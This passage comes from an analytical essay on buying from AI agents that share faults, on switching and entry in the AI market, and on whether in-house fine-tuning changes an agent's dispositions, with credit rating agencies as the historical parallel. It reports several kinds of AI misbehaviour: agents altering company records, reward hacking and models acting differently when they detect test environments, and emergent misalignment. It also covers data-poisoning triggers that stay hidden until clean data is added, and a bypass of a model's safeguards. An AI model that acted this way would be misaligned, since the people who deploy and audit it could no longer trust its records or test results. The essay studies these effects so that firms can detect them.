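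The formula doesn't depend on what the suppliers sell. If ten vendors each had a tenth of the market and all built their agents on one base model, the index would still be 1,000. A buyer unhappy with one vendor could switch to any of the other nine, but their agents would probably favor the same carton makers as the first.

One can correct for this with the earlier model of partly similar candidates, in which all the candidates share one draw with probability ρ. The index divided by 10,000, call it H, is the chance that two dollars picked at random went to the same supplier. The chance that they went either to the same supplier or to suppliers whose agents share a draw is

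H + (1 − H)ρ

Multiplying by 10,000 puts this back on the usual scale.

| Market | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo's 2026 shares | 4,070 | 7,030 | 9,410 |
| Ten equal suppliers | 1,000 | 5,500 | 9,100 |

With ten equal suppliers and ρ = 0.5, the corrected index is equivalent to about 1.8 independent suppliers, which matches the result from the formula for AI auditors. At ρ = 0.9, the index is nearly the same for three large suppliers as for ten equal ones.

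The right value of ρ depends on the fault. It was close to zero across developers for record tampering, so the uncorrected index is reasonably accurate there. The corrected index is probably more accurate for a habit such as choosing the familiar name.

### Customers who come and go

In October 2026 the economists Mark Egan, Dominic Russel, Claire Shi and Vincent Yao published the most detailed evidence so far on how readily people switch AI providers. They used anonymous credit and debit card records from the payments company Fiserv, covering 174 million American consumers and 114 billion transactions between January 2021 and April 2026, and concentrated on payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The main analysis kept only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, to be more confident of seeing that person's main card (Nordqvist, 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers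 as new models appear*). That left 82 million consumers. The records do not cover free accounts or subscriptions that employers pay for.

In April 2026, 2.9% of these consumers paid at least one of the four companies. After a year, 20% to 45% of subscribers were still paying, depending on the provider. Netflix and Spotify kept about 70% of theirs in the same data, according to Faisal (2026), in *Harvard Study*. Switching rose around major model releases. Many people paid for more than one service at once, but this became less common as the models grew more capable.

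Some subscribers who leave an AI provider stop paying for AI altogether, so low retention doesn't necessarily mean frequent switching. The timing of departures also suggests that many were only trying the product. Faisal reports that 23% of new OpenAI subscribers had left after one month and 45% after six. Of those still paying at six months, about 82% were still subscribed at twelve.

Egan and colleagues then estimated a demand model to find out how interchangeable customers find the services. A person who pays for both ChatGPT and Claude may like AI a lot, or may find that having one makes the other more useful. These explanations have different consequences for competition, and one month of payment data can't distinguish between them. By following the same people over time, the researchers could estimate how much a person values each service, how strongly those tastes are correlated, and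 what a second service adds for someone who already has one. They found that people differ a lot in how much they value AI but much less in which company they prefer, and that they increasingly treat the services as substitutes.

Subscribers were also very sensitive to price. According to Faisal, the model implies that a 10% price rise would cut demand by 46%. If that is what happens when one provider raises its price alone, a standard formula gives the most profitable margin as 10/46 of the price, or about 22%. For a vendor charging $120,000 a year, that would be a profit of about $26,000 instead of the $70,000 assumed earlier. With the same patience and the same 50% chance of detection, the threat of losing the customer would then deter misconduct worth up to about $117,000, down from $315,000. Easy switching makes dismissal cheaper to carry out, but it also leaves the vendor with less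 to lose. (Business customers may be less sensitive to price than consumers.)

### What easy switching says about k

For a consumer on a $20 plan, k is evidently small, because leaving takes only a few clicks and perhaps means losing some saved conversations. The manufacturer has to connect a new agent to its ordering systems, test it and train its staff, and a consumer's card payment doesn't measure those costs. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) cites a survey in which companies that sell software to businesses kept a median of 91% of their existing revenue from one year to the next. The measures are not directly comparable, but one would expect such a gap if businesses find it harder to leave.

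For firms that write their own software, changing models can be almost as easy as it is for consumers. Lisk (2026) notes in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* that OpenRouter's models share one API, so the technical obstacles to switching are fairly low. But Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that most firms concentrate their use on a single model, and they interpret the growing use of several models as a sign of experimentation.

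A low replacement cost, k, does help when candidates are alike. In the earlier numerical example, dismissal stops being worthwhile at a correlation of 0.8125 when k is 15, and at 0.9875 when k is 1.

The card records also do not show why people switched, such as whether an assistant had flattered them or altered a file. They switched around new releases, which suggests they were interested in what the new model could do, though price probably mattered too. Customers may regard two services as close substitutes because they behave alike, or because the customers have never seen the situations in which they behave differently. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails, for example, would not find out whether it alters company records.

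Competition has clearly affected prices. The economist Jason Furman, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Jason Furman on AI contestability* (2026), argues that easy switching has forced AI companies to pass the gains from innovation on to their users. His evidence is that the standard subscription has stayed at $20 a month for three years while the product improved greatly, and that the price of performance equal to GPT-4's fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens (the short pieces of text by which developers charge). Customers can compare prices before they buy, but they would need an audit to compare how much two purchasing agents overpay.

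### What keeps new developers out

The biggest obstacle for new suppliers is probably the computing power needed to train a leading model. Menlo puts business spending on using AI at $177 billion by September 2026 and calculates that each dollar spent on training models brought in $1.70 of that revenue, which implies about $104 billion of spending on training. A newcomer's investors would have to match most of that, in proportion to its size, without the revenue. SpaceXAI, the fastest recent entrant into business AI, already had the hardware. Its share of Ramp's businesses rose by 2.2 percentage points in October, and Kharazian says it has an immense advantage in computing power.

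Large cloud companies own much of the rest, and Harvard D3 notes that some have exclusive partnerships with developers. *Contested Ground* (2025) leaves open whether such arrangements reflect efficiency or a wish to control inputs that rivals need.

Established developers also have an advantage in data. Egan and colleagues point out that AI companies generally do not train on their business customers' data, so consumer subscriptions may matter more for improving later models. A newcomer with no users has no user conversations to train on. It could train on a rival's answers instead, but that would make it a less independent alternative.

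Few people have run training on this scale, so a new developer has to hire some of them away from its rivals. It also needs people to make the model safe to release. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

Entry is much easier further down the market. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis found that the numbers of models, developers and companies that run models for others grew rapidly on OpenRouter, and that the leaders changed often. Much of that growth came from developers that publish their models' weights.

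### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic abruptly had to withdraw its best model. It had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On June 12, the US government issued it an order citing national security. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged in, so it cut off everyone's access to both. Its other models stayed available.

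The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards so that it would identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that in its own tests, less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 became available again on July 1, 19 days after the order, though customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft regained access slightly later. The order was separate from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

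The programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. He recorded the first failure at 9:59 pm Eastern time, less than five hours after the order reached Anthropic (Willison, 2026). Users saw an error message with instructions to switch to Opus 4.8. For many customers, the nearest replacement was therefore an older model from the same developer.

There is only indirect evidence of what customers did next. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the restriction, and has since rebounded. In July, after Fable 5 had returned, Opus 4.8 was the largest item in Ramp's breakdown of spending on Anthropic's models, at 28.0%, according to Willison. This is consistent with most customers staying with Anthropic, but the figures do not show how many went elsewhere. Fable 5 had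 been on sale for only three days before the restriction, so few firms can have built much around it. An agent that had handled all of a firm's purchasing for two years would be much harder to replace.

A buyer who turned to OpenAI for its newest model would have met a similar obstacle. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Info-Tech Research Group put the first group at roughly 20 organisations. For a few days at the end of June, most customers could use neither company's latest model. Two suppliers can train their models independently and still depend on the same government for permission to sell them.

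### Models that a buyer can keep

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. A firm with its own copy does not need the developer's continued service, and the developer cannot withdraw the copy later. The firm can also keep its order and price data on its own machines.

Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones. Menlo reports that open-weight models account for 19% of business usage, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of spending. If the usage and spending figures cover the same market, a unit of use costs about 18% as much on an open-weight model as on a closed one. Measuring suppliers by spending therefore understates the importance of these models.

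Most of the best open-weight models come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. These models are usually some months behind the leading American ones, though the gap is smaller on some tasks. When Fable 5 returned, Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back* noted that a Chinese model had just matched a top American one on important cybersecurity tests. Some buyers cannot use Chinese models, perhaps because they supply the military or a customer's contract forbids it. Running the model on a local server keeps data in the building, but may not satisfy a rule about where the model came from.

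| The buyer's limits | Closed American models | Chinese open-weight models | Other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Orders must stay on its own machines | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| No Chinese models | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both | Usually not | No | Yes |

A firm with both limits has to choose from models that are generally weaker at difficult work. They may be good enough for buying cartons, but if they shared a fault, the firm would have few alternatives.

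Open weights let the manufacturer change the model itself, but they do not guarantee better conduct. In the simulated start-up, the open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot were among those that altered the company's records most often.

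## Does training an agent in-house produce different dispositions?

The manufacturer could train its own agent instead of looking for a better supplier. Companies use "in-house training" to mean three very different projects, and what the agent inherits from another company's model varies a good deal between them.

The cheapest option is to fine-tune a vendor's model through the vendor's own service. The manufacturer uploads a few thousand examples of well-placed orders, the vendor's computers do the training, and the manufacturer gets a private version that it can use but not download. The manufacturer controls the examples and a few settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights.

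The manufacturer could instead download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on its own or rented machines. The computing need not cost much. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used a single data-centre chip for each of its fine-tuning runs. Collecting good examples and testing the result would probably cost more. The manufacturer can save versions during training, inspect the weights and return to an earlier version if something goes wrong.

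The only way to avoid starting from another model's weights is to train a base model from scratch, which is far beyond the resources of a firm that wants to save $400,000 a year on cartons. When the programming-tool company Cursor started training a base model with SpaceXAI, it had access to computing power equal to a million Nvidia H100 chips.

| Project | Main cost | What the firm controls | What the agent inherits |
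|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning through a vendor's service | Fees, examples and testing | The examples and a few settings | The base model and the vendor's own fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning an open-weight model | Examples, testing and anything from one chip to a large cluster | The choice of base, the method and the finished weights | The base model and usually its developer's fine-tuning |
| Training a base model from nothing | A very large cluster and a research team | Everything, including the text | No weights, though much of the same web text and the same published methods |

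### What fine-tuning does to the weights

The simplest kind of fine-tuning takes a request and an example answer and adjusts the model's weights to make that answer more probable. The measure of error, called the loss, is the average of −log(probability) over the pieces of text in the answer. If the probability the model assigns to the right supplier's name rises from 10% to 50%, the loss on that name falls from 2.3 to 0.7.

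A firm can adjust all the weights or use LoRA, the cheaper method mentioned earlier. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, LoRA leaves it alone and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

W′ = W + sBA

Here s is a fixed scale, B has r columns and A has r rows. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With r = 32, a common choice, B and A together contain about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. Removing B and A restores the original model exactly.

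Both methods start from a model that has already been trained. Training stops once the model assigns the examples a high enough probability, and habits that the examples don't cover may remain unchanged. If the manufacturer's examples all concern cartons, training on them doesn't directly correct how the agent buys pallets.

### Evidence that old behaviour persists

The best-known argument for persistence comes from Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024). In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, they claimed that fine-tuned models tend to revert towards the behaviour they learned in the first stage of training, and called this tendency elasticity.

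In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned three Llama models on three sets of examples, saving a snapshot after each third of the data. They then trained later snapshots on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier snapshots on the answers of later ones. Training later snapshots on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, but the gap ranged from 0.0002 to about 0.1. This is weak evidence that models tend to revert to earlier behaviour, because the earlier snapshots' answers may have been easier to predict.

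In a second, more direct experiment, Ji and colleagues trained two small models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, and then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers behaved better at first but worse after the unsafe training. Most of the decline came early, before levelling off. The early decline was steeper in larger models, though the largest in that comparison had only 7 billion weights.

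Their explanation is that a model with limited capacity fits its larger sets of data at the expense of its smaller ones. When further training disturbs the model, the damage to its fit with each set is inversely proportional to the size of the set:

size₁ × damage₁ = size₂ × damage₂

When an agent is retrained, what it learned from the manufacturer's examples changes more than what the base model learned, just as the softer of two springs joined end to end stretches further. Taken literally, if the base model learned from 10 trillion words and the examples contain 10 million, a later update would damage what the agent learned from the examples a million times as much as the base model's learning. The manufacturer might teach its agent to compare quotes properly, then retrain it six months later for a new ordering system and find that the old favouritism has returned.

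*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) later applied the idea to individual examples, and argued that the examples furthest from what the model would already have produced do the most to trigger the reversion. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found another kind of inheritance. They could use a model's internal activity on a set of questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well it would behave on each question afterwards.

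### Narrow training with broad effects

The strongest evidence that fine-tuning can change dispositions comes from a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence to make money quickly. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It appeared in 20% of answers to eight questions they picked because the results were interesting, and in 6% of answers to 48 questions chosen in advance.

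In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect without any code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set made the model broadly misaligned, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. That difference matters to a firm that plans to train on its own past orders, since those contain overpayments nobody noticed. However, an AI model wrote the advice. When the researchers used data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the training had left it slightly incoherent. Ordinary purchasing records are therefore probably less dangerous than the experiments suggest.

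Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open-weight models on flawed code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two were significantly more misaligned in both of two runs, and these were the only instruction-trained models with more than 200 billion weights. Three more were misaligned in one run. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found large effects in much smaller models. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 sets of bad examples, and measured the change in each of eight kinds of misbehaviour as

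(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the model now always misbehaves. The average change ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. Domingues and colleagues used bad advice and other material as well as flawed code, and flawed code was among the sets with weaker effects. They also trained each combination only once, and Ministral became less capable as well as less well behaved, so part of its score may reflect incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B may have changed so little because, in 48 of its 64 layers, the standard LoRA set-up does not modify the part that combines information from different points in the text. A firm using this set-up could teach such a model a new task while barely changing its wider conduct, whether good or bad.

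Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models learned the task before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the skill by step 8 of 40, before its conduct deteriorated. Stopping early avoided the misalignment in five of the seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of the skill. Stopping early is easier with open weights. The researchers could not access intermediate versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, so they cut the size of each adjustment to 3% of the usual value. That removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the skill.

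### Can more training undo the damage?

Training on good examples can often suppress misalignment quickly. Wang and colleagues needed about 200 good examples to suppress the misalignment that flawed code had caused. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a version of Qwen2.5 returned to normal within 40 examples and remained normal after another attempt to misalign it.

But a repaired model can behave well only in ordinary tests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model trained on flawed code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. It gave almost no misaligned answers under standard conditions. When its instructions resembled those in the flawed code examples, the rate was ten times as high, though still only 0.41%. A purchasing agent always works under instructions that resemble its training, so the higher rate would apply to it.

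Narrow training may bring out something already present in the model, which would explain both the broad change and the easy repair. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found patterns that correspond to kinds of character, including a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did something similar in four open-weight models, then searched a million web documents for text that matched the patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) puts more weight on the erosion of earlier safety training. On either account, a model's behavior can change a great deal and still draw on what the model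 inherited.

Fine-tuning could change the manufacturer's agent in the wrong direction. If the project costs $50,000 and has a 70% chance of cutting the annual overpayment from $400,000 to $100,000, the expected saving in the first year is $210,000, for a net gain of $160,000. If there is also a 10% chance that the training introduces a new fault that costs $1 million, the net gain falls to $60,000. A test that caught half of these faults before the agent started work would be worth about $40,000, after subtracting the expected savings lost when the firm rejects an agent.

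### Training a character on purpose

Deliberate attempts to shape a model's character have been more encouraging. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open version of a method that large developers keep mostly private. The researchers wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, ranging from loving to malicious. They put those statements in the instructions of GLM 4.5 Air and had it answer requests. They then trained three smaller models to prefer GLM's answers to their own. Each smaller model also wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on both.

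To measure the change, they told each model to choose one of two traits to adopt, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without revealing which. A judge model worked out the choice from the answer, and 25,000 choices produced a ranking of about 150 traits. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training towards the loving character.

The new character was also fairly durable. In one test, the original model answered a question in its normal style and the trained model had to continue the conversation. A classifier could still recognise the intended character, scoring between 0.86 and 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 for models that had learned only from the larger model's answers, without the reflections and conversations.

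These results suggest that a developer's choices do not permanently fix a model's character. But training could also make firms' agents more alike. If the manufacturer and its rivals all fine-tune different models towards the same published description of a good buyer, ρ could rise. The experiment probably exaggerates this effect, because all three models learned from the same larger model, which also served as the judge.

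A more basic limitation is that this kind of training mainly changed how the models expressed themselves. When a user asked where to buy steroids, versions of Llama with five different characters all declined to help, each in its own voice. An agent trained this way could therefore become warmer in manner and still buy from the same carton makers. All three models had fewer than 10 billion weights, so larger ones may respond differently.

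### When good data activates bad data

A careful firm would check its training data first, perhaps by fine-tuning a trial model on each batch and looking for bad behaviour. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that this check can fail, because data designed to teach an unwanted trait can have little effect alone and then take effect when someone adds clean data of the same kind.

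In a harmless demonstration, the researchers trained a small model on 5,000 lists of numbers generated by a model instructed to speak German, using requests that all contained the same name. The trained model never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists with other names or none in the requests, it answered in German 72% of the time when a request contained the original name, and never otherwise. This demonstration relies on subliminal learning, but the researchers found the same pattern in settings that do not, including an image classifier.

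They also tried training on examples of an assistant gaming the way its work was scored. These examples alone left the rate of broadly misaligned answers at 6.7%, about the same as before training. Mixing them with good answers raised the rate to 15.7% under the instructions that had accompanied the bad examples, but did not change it under ordinary instructions.

A simplified version of the researchers' explanation needs only two numbers. Let a be how strongly the model associates the trait with the task, and b how strongly it associates it with the marker, such as the name. Every bad example contains both, so training on these alone requires only that

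a + b = 1

The model tends to settle near a = 1 and b = 0, tying the trait to the task, so the marker doesn't bring out the trait in a different task. Adding clean examples, which contain the task without the marker or the trait, forces a to 0 and therefore b to 1. The marker then brings out the trait in any task.

The manufacturer could run into this if it bought practice orders from a contractor and mixed them with its own. A trial of the contractor's orders alone might reveal nothing. The firm should test the model trained on the full mixture, and the tests should include any unusual feature found in only one batch, such as a plant code or a standard opening line. The experiments used small models. The effect needed a minimum number of bad examples, so a few stray bad orders are unlikely to cause it.

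### A product built on another developer's model

Cursor's programming agent shows that a company can change an open-weight model a great deal, and that its customers may learn little about the result. In March 2026 Cursor released Composer 2, a model for its own product. Cursor had a strong reason to want an alternative to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models because, as The Decoder pointed out, it had been depending on them while competing with both companies. Soon after the release, users spotted references to Kimi, and Cursor confirmed that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026).

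Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why the company chose Kimi K2.5 over two other Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Cursor tested the models on programming knowledge, keeping track of repeated edits to a file, and predicting Cursor's own code. Kimi scored highest only on programming knowledge, but Cursor judged it strong overall and efficient on the company's systems. None of the tests measured honesty or other conduct.

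The training was far more extensive than ordinary fine-tuning. Cursor first continued training the base model on a large collection of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning in simulated sessions of its product, adjusting all the weights. A Cursor executive said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model, so Cursor's own training accounted for the other three quarters. On Cursor's own test of programming work, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%.

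Cursor also trained some aspects of behaviour, rewarding good communication and coding style and penalising habits such as leaving to-do lists unfinished. During training, the model started writing long stretches of its reasoning in code comments, and Cursor added rewards to correct problems like this. Cursor also tested, among other things, whether the model followed instructions, coped with interruptions and refrained from editing code when the user had only asked a question.

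These are real changes in disposition that Cursor's users would notice, but they don't show whether the training changed the model's willingness to hide wrongdoing. In the simulated start-up described earlier, a later Kimi model, K2.6, altered the company's records in 17 of 20 runs. Cursor's report gives no comparable figure for Composer 2. Outsiders would have had trouble producing one, because VentureBeat found no sign at launch that the model was available outside Cursor's product.

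The same kind of training could also have made some conduct worse. Redwood Research's version of Kimi K2.5 learned to cheat when automatic tests scored its programming. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that when the model recognises an artificial environment, it behaves differently and tries tricks to get a better reward. Cursor tried to make its training environments resemble real sessions, which should help, but the model might recognise a customer's test more easily.

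Cursor used the same Kimi base for its next model, Composer 2.5, before starting on the much larger one with SpaceXAI. Cursor says the larger model will take ten times as much computing in total. Moon (2026) reported in July, in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, that SpaceXAI had meanwhile trained Grok 4.5 with help from Cursor. According to Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, SpaceX has since bought Cursor, and the product is now called Grok Build. Customers who had chosen Cursor to avoid depending on a large AI developer are therefore now dealing with one.

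### Could the manufacturer tell?

The manufacturer can check for its original complaint fairly easily, because the habit is common and leaves a record. If the old agent gives 60% of comparable orders to its favourite carton makers and the new one gives them 30%, a trial of about 40 orders for each agent would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If training cut the rate of falsified reports from 2% to 1%, the firm would need about 2,300 trials of each agent for the same chance of detecting the change. It would need about 730 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer at the 0.41% rate reported for the repaired GPT-4o.

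A single overall score would not be enough. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical scores on the eight questions most researchers use. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour, most often deception. Gemma-4-31B changed by an average of 0.079 across all eight kinds, but by 0.425 on deception. If it had deceived in half of the relevant cases before, a change of that size would mean it deceived in about 71% of them afterwards.

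The firm also needs something to compare the new agent with. Domingues and colleagues, like Schreiber and Goldstein, trained a second copy of each model on good answers to the same or similar requests, which let them separate the effect of bad examples from the effect of fine-tuning in general. The manufacturer could do this with a batch of orders that its best buyers had corrected by hand. If the copy trained on the corrected orders behaves well and the one trained on the raw orders doesn't, the fault is in the records.

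With open weights, the firm could also inspect the model's internals. Wang and colleagues found that they could sometimes detect a problem from the toxic-persona pattern before it showed in the model's answers. A customer of a vendor's fine-tuning service can't do this, because it never sees the weights. Even with access, the firm could find only patterns that someone has learned to recognise, and a preference for three carton makers may not be one of them.

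As when comparing vendors, the final trial should match the agent's everyday work, including small orders that the manufacturer doesn't normally audit. If the new agent still favours the same makers in that trial, the manufacturer has paid for training that didn't remove the unwanted disposition.

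## What happened when clients could switch only among similar credit rating agencies?

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. They grade each borrower or bond, on S&P's scale from AAA down to D, for default. Bonds graded BBB− or better are "investment grade" and the rest are "speculative grade", or junk. Few investors can study tens of thousands of bonds themselves, so they leave much of that work to the agencies. For decades most investors have relied on the same three agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch. Before 2008 these agencies gave their top grade to thousands of mortgage securities that turned out to be very risky, and clients had little reason or opportunity to find a better judge.

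### Who pays and who can switch

Investors originally paid for ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, explain that this depended on stopping subscribers from passing the ratings on. In the early 1970s, about when cheap photocopying spread, the agencies began charging issuers (the companies, governments and banks that sell bonds) instead, and investors saw the ratings for free. In 2008 S&P charged corporate issuers up to 0.0425% of a bond's value, with a minimum of $67,500, so a $500 million bond could bring in as much as $212,500.

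Issuers want high ratings because they lower borrowing costs. If a better rating cuts the interest rate on a $500 million bond by 0.2 percentage points, the issuer saves $1 million a year. Investors want an accurate rating before they buy a bond, but once they own it, they may prefer that the agency not downgrade it. In 2007 Raymond McDaniel, then chief executive of Moody's, complained to the company's board that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends" (quoted in Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*).

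A credit rating agency works partly for investors, but the issuer can dismiss it. The issuer has good reason to leave an agency that is too strict and no reason to leave one that is too generous. A credible threat of dismissal can therefore make the agency's conduct worse.

### How three agencies became hard to avoid

Regulators gave ratings an official role long before the crisis. In 1936, American bank regulators barred banks from holding bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, began using ratings to decide how much capital brokers needed to hold against their bonds, so it had to specify whose ratings counted. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), SEC staff decided that S&P, Moody's and Fitch qualified as "nationally recognized" agencies, without defining the term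 or explaining how other agencies could qualify. The SEC added only four more by 2000, and by the end of that year mergers had absorbed all four into Fitch.

Private contracts had a similar effect. Many pension funds and fund managers work under guidelines that name the agencies whose ratings they must use, and some bond indices include only bonds that particular agencies have rated. Until 2005, an important index run by the bank Lehman Brothers used the lower of Moody's and S&P's ratings, so a bond counted as junk if either agency rated it junk. Lehman then added Fitch and began using the middle of the three ratings, so if only one of Moody's and S&P rated a bond junk, a higher rating from Fitch could make it investment grade in the index.

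Investors who distrusted all three agencies could do their own research, but they still had to follow rules that depended on the agencies' ratings. A new agency had trouble attracting issuers until investors accepted its ratings, and investors had little reason to accept ratings that few issuers used.

### The mortgage securities

A mortgage security gives investors a claim on the payments from a pool of home loans. Banks usually divided these claims into layers. The bottom layer takes the first losses, and the top layer loses money only after the layers below it have lost everything. A pool of risky loans can therefore have a very safe top layer, as long as the loans don't all default together.

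Suppose a pool contains 100 loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and the top layer loses money only if more than 20 of them default. If the loans are independent, the top layer has about a 0.08% chance of losing money, or one in 1,200. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that house prices fall nationally, and each loan's chance of default is 37% if they fall and 7% if they don't. Each loan's overall chance of default is still 10%, but the top layer now has about a 10% chance of losing money. An agency that ignored the common cause would understate the risk by a factor of more than 100, and a second agency that also ignored it would appear to confirm the first one's estimate.

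Two official inquiries reported on the results in 2011. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's had given its top grade, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. By comparison, only six private companies in the United States held that grade in early 2010. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. A Senate subcommittee reported that the agencies had cut to junk more than 90% of the triple-A ratings on securities from 2006 and 2007 that were backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit records.

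The Senate investigators found that between 2004 and 2007, both Moody's and S&P used models that relied on data that could not show how newer, riskier kinds of mortgage would perform. Much of that data came from years of rising house prices, when borrowers in trouble could usually sell or refinance. The commission found that Moody's had no model designed for subprime securities until late 2006, after it had rated nearly 19,000 of them.

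These findings describe a shared blind spot, but they don't include a correlation like the ones researchers have calculated for AI models. The Senate subcommittee also blamed pressure to win market share and to please the investment banks that brought in the business. The commission called the three agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown".

A bank selling these securities could easily have switched rating agencies, but the ratings suited it. By contrast, Hirschman's dissatisfied customers move from one faulty brand to another because they want a better product.

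### What Fitch's growth did to its rivals' ratings

Many policymakers wanted more competition between agencies, and Fitch's expansion let researchers study its effects. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn used this variation to study whether S&P's and Moody's ratings changed where those agencies faced more competition.

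They looked for three signs of quality. A rating should keep the same meaning over time, so a general rise in grades counts as a decline in quality. It should agree with the market's view of the bond, as shown by its yield, the return investors demand for holding it. It should also help predict default.

All three got worse as Fitch's share grew. When that share rose by 14 percentage points, a typical amount of variation in the data, companies' ratings rose by 0.19 steps on average, equivalent to moving about one company in five up one step, such as from A− to A. Comparing each company only with itself over time and allowing for changes in its finances reduced the effect to about one company in nine. For individual bonds, it was about one in 17. The effect was larger for companies with more debt, which benefit most from a good rating. Ratings also explained less of the variation in bond yields.

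The result for defaults was more striking. In industries where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as investment grade. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely to default. (For this test, low and high mean the 25th and 75th percentiles of Fitch's share.)

Becker and Milbourn found little sign that Fitch had grown fastest in industries where companies were improving or defaults were hard to predict, which would have meant that competition was not to blame. Fitch's share was unrelated to industries' profits or their demand for debt, and companies' accounts predicted default at least as well where Fitch was strong. The researchers also repeated the analysis using the growth expected from Fitch's position in 1995, which later events could not have affected.

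Their preferred explanation is that a good reputation is worth less in a more competitive market. It can take years to discover that a rating was wrong, so an agency that rates carefully gives up revenue now to protect its future profits. Under the earlier condition for deterrence, if a new rival takes a third of an agency's profit, the largest gain from inflated ratings that the agency will resist also falls by a third.

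This is some of the best real-world evidence that competition can weaken deterrence by leaving agents with less to lose. But it covers only corporate bonds, so it can't show that competition caused the failure in mortgage securities, where Fitch already had a substantial presence.

### Shopping for the best rating

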